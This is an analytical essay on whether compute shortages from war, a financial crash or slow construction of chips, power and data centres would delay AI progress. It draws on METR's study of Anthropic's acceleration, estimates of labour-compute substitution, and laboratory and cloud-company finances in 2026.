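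Any large data centre would also become a target, as Amazon's already have in the Gulf. The Taiwan post suggests that the United States and China could delay general AI significantly if they attacked each other's chip plants and computing centres hard enough. Conflict is therefore most likely to speed up AI while it remains a rivalry, because governments can then spend more and still find chips to buy. But if Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right, the same rivalry gives China a reason to attack Taiwan, where those chips are made.

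## How far algorithmic progress depends on compute

If researchers can keep finding better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, a compute shock affects only one of the two factors in effective compute, which favours the software view. If they can't, the shock both shrinks training runs and slows improvement in algorithms. That would favour the compute view and make a war over Taiwan more damaging to AI progress.

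Algorithmic progress could depend on compute in two ways. A new method may improve results only in a large training run, and researchers may need a lot of compute to discover it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The best evidence on the first point comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions produced this gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, replaced its modern parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error.

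Most of the inventions individually improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, they improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. Including published estimates for changes the team hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which still left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

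Scale could explain most of that gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Removing the improvements made since 2017 hardly changed how a Transformer scaled. The table shows the team's extrapolation of these trends to 2023 training budgets.

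| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets | Larger at larger scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to early Transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

The total amounts to 11.7 doublings, and the two gains that grow with scale account for 10.4 of them, or 88%.

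This makes algorithmic progress hard to measure. A laboratory could invent nothing, train the same kind of model with more compute each year, and still seem to improve its algorithms by 63% a year if its models were compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two widens with scale. A comparison with an ordinary Transformer would show no improvement. Progress of this kind would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. As a crude illustration, if measured algorithmic progress is threefold a year and 88% of it (in doublings) comes from larger training runs, freezing compute would reduce progress to 3^0.12 ≈ 1.14, or 14% a year.

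That is close to a worst case, because a company whose compute stops growing can still do large training runs. If compute had been frozen at 2023's scale and someone had then invented the Transformer, developers could have had the full 352-fold gain without buying more chips. Scale dependence is a bigger problem for a company that loses compute or never had much. But a freeze could make inventions harder to spot. A method that helps a lot at full scale may look unremarkable in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues think some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale.

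*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. A burst of ideas from AI researchers would then raise capability up to a limit, and further gains would wait for more compute. The paper treats the MIT evidence for scale dependence as conclusive, which seems too strong. The largest networks in those experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the extrapolated gains depend heavily on how LSTMs scale. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow their gap with transformers. The MIT study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became a major source of progress.

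### Whether researchers can replace compute

Whether discovery itself takes compute depends on how easily a company can replace experiments with researchers' thinking. More or better researchers might design each experiment more carefully and need fewer of them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute and a company then uses 20% more compute per researcher, σ is about 2. If the company needs the two in a fixed ratio, like nuts and bolts, σ is 0.

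The table applies the standard formula to an imaginary laboratory in which labour and experiment compute start out equally important. The middle columns show total research effort, as a multiple of its starting level, when labour grows but compute stays fixed.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Labour needed to make up for losing half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
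| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 1.6 times as much |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No amount is enough |

When σ is below 1, the stock of compute limits total research effort, however many AI researchers the company runs, but there is no such limit when σ is above 1. The rule Kwa used to convert researcher uplift into research speed assumes that σ is exactly 1.

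In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute for 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how compute per researcher changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

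They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. The first uses the amount of compute as the research input and gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can replace compute fairly easily. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier model. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means labour can't replace experiments at all.

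A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much compute. It seems to have shifted heavily toward the cheaper input, and σ is 2. But suppose its frontier model also takes 100 times as much compute to train. Each researcher can then run the same number of frontier-sized experiments as before, and each experiment costs 10 times as much. The ratio of experiments to researchers hasn't changed despite a tenfold rise in the relative price of experiments, so σ is 0.

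Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the frontier model. The MIT results give some support to both. The smaller improvements since 2017 seem to work about equally well at every size tested, so researchers could have found them in small experiments. But the two largest gains become much more obvious with scale.

The data are too weak to decide. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Whitfill's later forecast with Snodin and Becker put training at only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. The two ratios are hard to reconcile unless they rest on different definitions of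 research compute.

The first estimate is also less robust than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe it as qualitatively the same in every check, but it fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently. With a standard error of about 0.1, 0.89 is statistically compatible with 1, and neither version of the estimate rules out much of the table.

Some newer theoretical work does not address this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI labour replaces human labour but explicitly excludes bottlenecks in training and experiment compute. A forecast built on such a model can't show how a chip shortage would affect progress.

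### Limits on research in parallel

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips and AI researchers may not be able to use them all productively at once, because teams working in parallel can discover the same algorithm. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a theoretical study for Epoch AI, that most growth models wrongly assume that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast.

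Some steps also have to wait for others. If each round of experiments takes two weeks and depends on the results of the last, a laboratory can complete 26 rounds a year. Ten times as many chips and researchers would let it try more variants in each round, but it would still complete 26 rounds unless the experiments themselves ran faster.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share their notes instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model also tend to think alike, so many may pursue the same ideas. The long-run effect depends on how fast the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If these tools keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, progress can accelerate as the usual models predict. If they lag somewhat, progress accelerates more slowly,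 and if they lag far enough, automation raises the growth rate only once.

Nobody has measured how close laboratories are to such a limit. If waiting time is what holds research back, extra AI labour achieves less than the software view implies, and losing some chips does less harm than the compute view implies.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about automated research is METR's investigation at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

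The public evidence for METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Mowshowitz, recent unreleased models helped raise the central estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. These figures are for well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far they apply to other work.

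METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the most important steps, because the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. They would need this information to work out how much of the algorithmic progress depended on compute. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

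Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, and it measures a share of work rather than a share of progress. If AI took over 26% of the tasks and people divided their time among the rest, each remaining task would get only 1.35 times as much human labour (1 / 0.74). Most of any large speed-up would therefore have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

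Cotra reports that Anthropic employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold. That is close to the tenfold gain in labour that Cotra calculated would be needed to double overall progress. The match is less meaningful because both numbers are rough and developers have misjudged their own speed before.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since both groups had AI, the gain over working without it could be larger. But this was a pilot with a single task, and speeding up a script is very different from choosing a research direction.

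### Compute's part in the acceleration

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, but experiment compute could have. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research labour and experiment compute would have grown together. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they have far more ideas to test, and the company has good reason to give them four times the experiment compute. Research then goes four times as fast under the rule that Kwa also used, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour contributes a factor of 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 and compute a factor of 4^0.45 ≈ 1.9.

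On a logarithmic scale, that is a split of 55% to 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The interviews offer some support, since one Anthropic researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck and only ideas and compute still were.

The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the extra experiment compute from what a sensible company would do. A company has to buy chips for experiments or divert them from training and customers, and they may get more expensive as it takes more of them. If the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, AI's share would return to 80%. Regular figures on how Anthropic allocates its compute would test the argument, which requires experiment compute to grow faster than before because steady growth would only sustain the old pace.

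METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. It makes sense to credit AI with the gains from Anthropic's extra experiment compute, since the company would have had less reason to buy it if AI hadn't produced so many ideas to test. But in a chip shortage Anthropic couldn't buy that compute, and the fourfold speed-up in the example would shrink to 2.1-fold. Tadepalli's split is therefore more useful for predicting the effect of a shock. METR may have found no bottlenecks because a company that can still get more chips is unlikely to run into one.

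A possible rival explanation, which needs neither AI labour nor extra experiments, is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models had shown a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

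One of METR's results fits this explanation well. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration since October 2025 fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold, as one would expect if OpenAI had already had its jump. METR suggests two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. But 1.4-fold is still an acceleration, and time horizons are also growing faster than in 2025. The frontier as a whole therefore seems to have accelerated somewhat, though METR has also changed its tasks. A late jump from reinforcement learning probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, but the public evidence can't show how much.

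### An experiment to separate the explanations

We lack evidence on what happens when AI labour grows and compute doesn't. A laboratory could find out by giving four groups of teams the same research problem. One group would work with the usual AI labour and experiment compute, a second would get ten times the AI labour, a third ten times the compute, and a fourth ten times both. The experimenters would measure how long each group took to reach the same improvement, as METR did in its pilot, so that no group looked slow because it had moved on to harder problems.

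The second group matters most. If labour and compute start out equally important, it should work about 4.6 times as fast as the first group when σ is 2.58, but only 1.8 times as fast when σ is 0.5. The third group would show whether extra compute speeds up research without extra labour, and the fourth whether each makes the other more effective. If even the fourth group gained little, waiting time or coordination would probably be the limit. Trammell proposes a related test in which growing numbers of AI agents try to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently in a fixed time. It would show when additional agents begin to duplicate one another's work.

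AI researchers complicate the design because they also run on chips. Capping only the compute for experiments would show whether ideas can replace experiments, but to imitate a real shortage, the laboratory would have to cap all of a team's chips and let it choose between more AI researchers and more experiments. The laboratory would also have to retest the best methods in much larger training runs. Otherwise the capped teams might appear to do well because they had found many small improvements, even if they had missed a method that helps only at scale.

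Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ, but small trials can't fully settle whether algorithmic progress depends on frontier-sized experiments. To test that, a leading company would need to cap the compute of some randomly chosen research teams for several months, keep giving them better AI, and compare their discoveries with the other teams'. If the capped teams kept up and their methods worked in full-sized runs, the result would strongly support the software view. If they fell further behind as the frontier models grew, a compute shock would slow algorithmic progress as well as training.

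## Whether a financial crash would cut frontier compute

If a market crash soon left frontier laboratories with fewer chips than they had planned for, the compute view would be more plausible, and forecasts extrapolated from boom years would give dates that are too early. If the laboratories could keep adding chips for a year or two after a crash, the software view would be more plausible, because AI would have that time to take over more of the research.

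A "crash" can mean three things: a fall in share prices, which doesn't by itself affect compute; a fall in purchases of new chips, which slows the growth of compute; or existing chips going out of use, which reduces the total. Owners have little reason to switch off working chips, because rents could fall by 90% and still cover the cost of electricity. The main dispute is therefore whether falling share prices lead companies to buy fewer chips, which depends on whose money pays for them.

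### Who pays for the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent most of it from cloud companies, which pay for it up front. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. About a third of Amazon's share went to businesses other than its cloud division. The four companies' combined guidance for the whole year is $720–740 billion. They have given no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year.

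The companies used to pay for this spending comfortably out of profits. Over the past 12 months, their free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure) was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, although a European fine and a build-up of chips for sale explain part of Google's shortfall. Raising capital expenditure from about $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion, more than four times that 12-month free cash flow. Unless their profits grow very fast, the companies will have to borrow or use up savings.

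Lenders have so far been willing to finance frontier compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. About $34.5 billion of it is for Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of this borrowing. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion, whose lenders are also repaid first. Developers borrowed the other $15.2 billion for five data centres, with Google backing the rent.

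These terms suggest that a crash would do little harm if it only made borrowing more expensive. If the lenders of the largest portion, $24 billion, had also demanded 8.5%, interest would have cost $660 million more a year, under 2% of what Anthropic now spends on compute. The greater danger is that lenders would refuse new loans or that Broadcom and Google would stop offering guarantees. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit compute in the near term, partly because lenders committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But they made those commitments in a rising market, and a crash would hurt the guarantors too.

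Shareholders are another source of funding. In February, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic (GIC, 2026). Anthropic's shares now trade publicly. Gulf funds have also invested heavily in AI.

### What the laboratories earn and owe

Customers pay for a growing part of the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). The two companies have diverged since then.

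| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | $81 billion (October) | $50 billion (November) |
| Compute spending | Close to $40 billion a year | About $50 billion in 2026 |
| Annual growth in compute spending | 4-fold | 3-fold |

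Anthropic's quarterly results come from its stock market filing, as summarised by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The Next Web reported OpenAI's. The growth rates come from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI estimate from November. It also shows how recent this spending is, since Anthropic spent just $433 million on compute in 2023. The adjusted results leave out costs such as pay in shares, and the two companies may not adjust in the same way.

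Without those adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). About half of that went on short-term deals, which cost much more than multi-year contracts. A crash that reduced demand elsewhere would probably make short-term compute cheaper, which would help any laboratory that still had cash.

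The bigger risk for Anthropic is its spending commitments. Its early November filing listed about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute. A later filing put the total at $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Both totals seem incomplete, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the first total.

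Anthropic's $451.6 billion in commitments averages about $107 billion a year, more than its annualized revenue in October. If compute stayed at 58% of revenue, the company would need to earn about $185 billion a year on average, 2.3 times the October figure. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, revenue would reach that level in under seven months. But Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, points out that customers mostly pay for what they use, often without long-term contracts. They can leave quickly, while Anthropic's commitments run for years. Anthropic does have $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about 16 months of the average commitment.

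### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The slide in AI shares that began in October 2026 is a partial test. By the end of the month, Nasdaq-listed companies had lost about $2 trillion in value, according to a Guardian estimate cited in EconoTimes' *AI Spending Concerns Push U.S. Tech Stocks Lower After Earnings Reports* (2026). Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% on 29 October, their worst trading day ever, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. Amazon's shares fell about 7% that evening. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported results, and its finance chief said demand for its cloud services still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

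Stocks fell more sharply on 5 November, two days after American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The main index of chipmakers' shares did worse, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

On 4 December that index fell another 6.4% and Nvidia lost nearly 8%. 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) gives two main causes. OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat for two months and was almost 20% below the company's internal expectations. Nvidia also confirmed that its quarterly report would be late because it had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Even so, the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, only slightly below its level after the November fall.

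Spending plans have hardly changed. In late October, Microsoft cut its 2026 estimate by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity. Meta raised the lower end of its range by the same amount. Google and Amazon kept their plans even as investors sold their shares. Anthropic's commitments were slightly higher in the filing reported on 10 November than in the one from a week earlier.

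The cloud companies announced those plans before the November fall and will normally update them with their next results in early 2027. The autumn has therefore shown that companies can keep spending through several weeks of falling share prices, but it is too early to tell what they would do after a year of falling prices.

### Todd's argument and earlier busts

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that AI shares could crash. Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than half several times, and option prices implied about a 15% chance of another such fall within a year. AI revenue would have to grow enormously to justify the spending on chips, so one year in which it failed to double could trigger a sell-off, even if models kept improving. Todd expected a crash to delay AI modestly by reducing investment, and a 50% fall might add a couple of years to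 his own forecasts.

A reader of his post thought the effect could be larger, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field, and a burst bubble would disrupt both. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but replied that share prices could crash without one, especially since the big cloud companies' revenues hold up well in recessions. He added that past investment had already secured much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut spending now, the effects might take a couple of years to appear, and by then further advances might have attracted new money. After this reply, the reader thought it less likely that falling investment and disappointing progress would reinforce each other.

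Todd conceded that cloud companies' spending had grown relative to their revenue since he wrote the post, and that more of it seemed to rely on debt. The 2026 free cash flow figures make this a bigger weakness in his argument. His point about delay is still sound. Anthropic's TPU lenders, for instance, are releasing their money in about 16 stages over just over a year, and Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Companies can renegotiate contracts like these, but usually only at a cost.

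Nvidia's history supports Todd's distinction between share prices and investment. Its shares lost more than half their value in late 2018, largely because cryptocurrency miners stopped buying its graphics cards. Data-centre sales grew only 2% in the following financial year, from $2.93 billion to $2.98 billion, according to its annual reports. They then more than doubled, partly because of an acquisition. In 2022 its shares fell about 60%, but data-centre sales rose 41% that financial year. Total data-centre computing power therefore kept growing through both falls. But the falls mostly reflected slumps in other markets, such as gaming and cryptocurrency, and cloud companies could easily fund AI spending because it was still small.

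The telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002 is a more worrying precedent, because investors had borrowed heavily to build networks ahead of demand. American carriers cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. But their networks kept carrying traffic, and new owners bought cables for a small fraction of their original cost.

Chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than optical fibre, which can last for decades. Google gives its servers a useful life of six years. World compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, about 85% of it is less than two years old. If chip purchases stopped, that share would still be within a six-year life at the end of 2030. The telecoms companies had laid far more fibre than they could use, so their customers could grow for years without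 new investment. AI companies have no comparable store of idle chips. To keep growing through a bust, the leading laboratories would have to take over chips that somebody else is using.

### Room to grow in a flat market

Frontier labs might be able to keep adding compute after a crash by taking over capacity that others now use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI included, the total is probably less than half. The rest serves smaller AI companies and cloud customers, or runs tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

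In Epoch AI's example, two laboratories together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year (4 / 3), reaching 20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84% after five years. The table adds two versions in which a crash keeps world chip purchases at last year's level.

| Years | Normal growth, laboratories quadruple | Flat purchases, laboratories quadruple | Flat purchases, laboratories double |
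|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | 24% |
| 2 | 36% | Impossible | 34% |
| 3 | 47% | Impossible | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | Impossible | 87% |

In a flat market, two laboratories that kept quadrupling their compute each year would reach 80% of the world total in about 18 months and run out of chips to take soon afterwards. If they only doubled it each year, they could continue for almost four years. A crash would therefore make the period of fast growth much shorter, but would not end it immediately.

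This sort of transfer has already happened. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for up to $15 billion a year, together with part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic more compute but did not increase the frontier's total, because xAI is also a frontier laboratory. In a flat market, total frontier compute could grow only by drawing chips from smaller companies or other uses. Failing start-ups might give theirs up cheaply. Meta would be less willing to give up the chips it uses to choose advertisements, because those systems bring in most of its revenue.

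Laboratories' room to grow by taking a larger share of world compute is also shrinking. With world compute growing 2.6-fold a year instead of threefold, the two laboratories in Epoch AI's example would reach an 80% share in a little over three years instead of almost five. Epoch AI doesn't expect growth to stop suddenly at that point, because flat capital expenditure would still add chips and companies could train new models on the chips they already had. But quadrupling compute each year would then require capital expenditure to more than double annually, which Epoch AI thinks would be possible only if growth in the whole economy accelerated dramatically.

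### When outside money stops

The strongest objection is that a crash could hit the leading labs hardest, just when they needed to outbid everyone else. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Once it had spent its reserves, it would have to cut its costs by about half or find new investors. Anthropic nearly covers its costs, but it needs rapid growth to meet its commitments. Google and Meta can fund their labs from search and advertising, although both companies' free cash flow is now negative too.

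A laboratory short of money could keep its chips but move some from research to serving paying customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. If it moved half of its research chips to serving customers, it could meet 50% more demand but would have half as much compute for experiments and training. World compute would stay the same, but frontier research would slow within months. This is the quickest way for a crash to delay AI, and the baked-in growth Todd describes would not prevent it.

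*Finance and AI Timelines*, a response to the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts such a turn towards profit. It argues that in a bear market, investors would push AI companies into products such as customer-service agents. Building an AI researcher would get less money because it pays off only if it leads to general AI. That argument has weakened because coding agents have since become one of the industry's main sources of growth, so work on better AI programmers now also pays in the short term.

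One reply to the post was that frontier AI could survive inside large, profitable technology companies, or with state backing, even if companies that depend on venture capital failed. That seems likely for the frontier as a whole. But a takeover of a failing company could delay progress by a year or so if researchers left or the new owner preferred other products.

### A crash as evidence about the technology

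A crash could also change forecasts by revealing something about AI, such as a technical obstacle to progress. A forecaster should separate this from the loss of funding, because a technical obstacle might last much longer than a funding shortage, which can end within a year or two.

How much a forecaster can learn about AI progress from a crash depends on its cause. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that progress is about to stall. She puts the probability of a crash at 60% if a stall is coming and 30% if it isn't. After a crash, her estimate of a stall should rise to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24) = 33%. If she then learns that a rise in interest rates caused the crash, and would have done so whether or not AI was stalling, her estimate should go back to 20%. She should still allow for the slowdown that the lost investment could cause.

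By this standard, the autumn's falls are weak evidence about the technology. The November fall followed a vote on data centres, and Nvidia's accounting problems have no bearing on what models can do. Alphabet's shares fell partly because investors feared that AI was taking users from Google Search, which would suggest that AI works well. OpenAI's flat revenue is more relevant, because customers had shown little enthusiasm for its latest model, GPT-6.2. But on the day OpenAI's disappointing sales helped push Nvidia down nearly 8%, Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record. If investors had lost faith in frontier AI, they would have sold Anthropic's shares too.

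Share prices may be a poor guide to progress towards advanced AI. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that, when it was written, investors were valuing AI as about as transformative as the search engine. If so, they could become more pessimistic about profits without learning anything about general AI. Nvidia's shares might even fall if AI became good enough to design chips. A prolonged fall in customer revenue across all the leading laboratories, with prices for equally good models unchanged, would be better evidence of a technical problem.

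### What would settle it

The cloud companies' guidance for 2027 will be the first real test. If AI shares stayed well below their peak for a year and the four companies still spent about $1 trillion, people who hold the compute view would have to treat share prices as a minor influence. If the companies cut their plans, chip rental prices would help explain why. If purchases fell while rents rose, buyers wanted more compute than investors would fund or suppliers could deliver, and delivery delays like Microsoft's would help show which. If rents fell too, customers wanted less compute.

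Forecasters would also need to know how the laboratories used their chips. They can use Epoch AI's estimates of each company's compute to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing by taking a larger share of the world total. They would need regular figures on the split between research and customers to tell whether the added compute went into developing frontier models. If both laboratories kept expanding their research compute through a year of flat chip purchases, a crash would look much less dangerous to AI progress. The delay would begin long before the world ran short of chips if they cut research as soon as funding tightened.

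## How chips, power and building times limit compute growth

Compute growth could slow even without a crash or war, because chip plants, power stations and data centres take years to build. Capabilities would then arrive later than past trends imply, even in a calm period, which would support the compute view. The software view would also be tested sooner, since better algorithms would have to supply more of the progress. If compute supply keeps growing at its recent pace, extrapolated trends remain a reasonable baseline, and a shock could cause a larger slowdown than it would if growth had already slowed.

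### Why longer waits slow growth

The best-developed argument for a slowdown, from Edelman and Ho (Epoch AI, 2025), is that bigger projects have longer lead times because they need things that take longer to build. Lead time means the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting AI model.

| What a laboratory's expansion requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
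| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The wait grows from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, a span of four tenfold steps. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about a year, though Edelman and Ho concede that the figure could be as low as four months.

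A long wait doesn't slow growth by itself. A company that orders compute three years ahead still grows 2.2-fold a year if each year's order is 2.2 times the last. Growth slows if the waits get longer and investors want to see how one expansion pays off before they fund the next. Suppose investors will always fund a tenfold increase in compute once the last expansion has paid off. If each expansion takes three years to do so, compute grows about 2.2-fold a year. The table shows how growth changes if the next expansion takes four years, the one after it five, and the third six.

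| Compute, relative to the start | Years if every expansion takes 3 years | Years if the waits lengthen | Annual growth with longer waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 4 | 1.8-fold |
| 100 times | 6 | 9 | 1.6-fold |
| 1,000 times | 9 | 15 | 1.5-fold |

Growth falls by almost half on a logarithmic scale even though this investor always has the money and is willing to spend it. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace the total would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. The simple example above gives a delay of about three years instead of five, so the length of the delay depends a good deal on how the lead times add up.

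The slowdown hasn't come so far. OpenAI's compute spending is now tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. One reason is that buyers stopped waiting for results. For most of 2026, AI laboratories and large cloud companies took nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), which relays data from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. Another reason is that some builders cut construction times. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. But Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will probably take four to five years. The slowdown may still come, because laboratories are only now reaching the scales at which the longest waits apply.

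### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines processor silicon (advanced logic) with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for memory and packaging.

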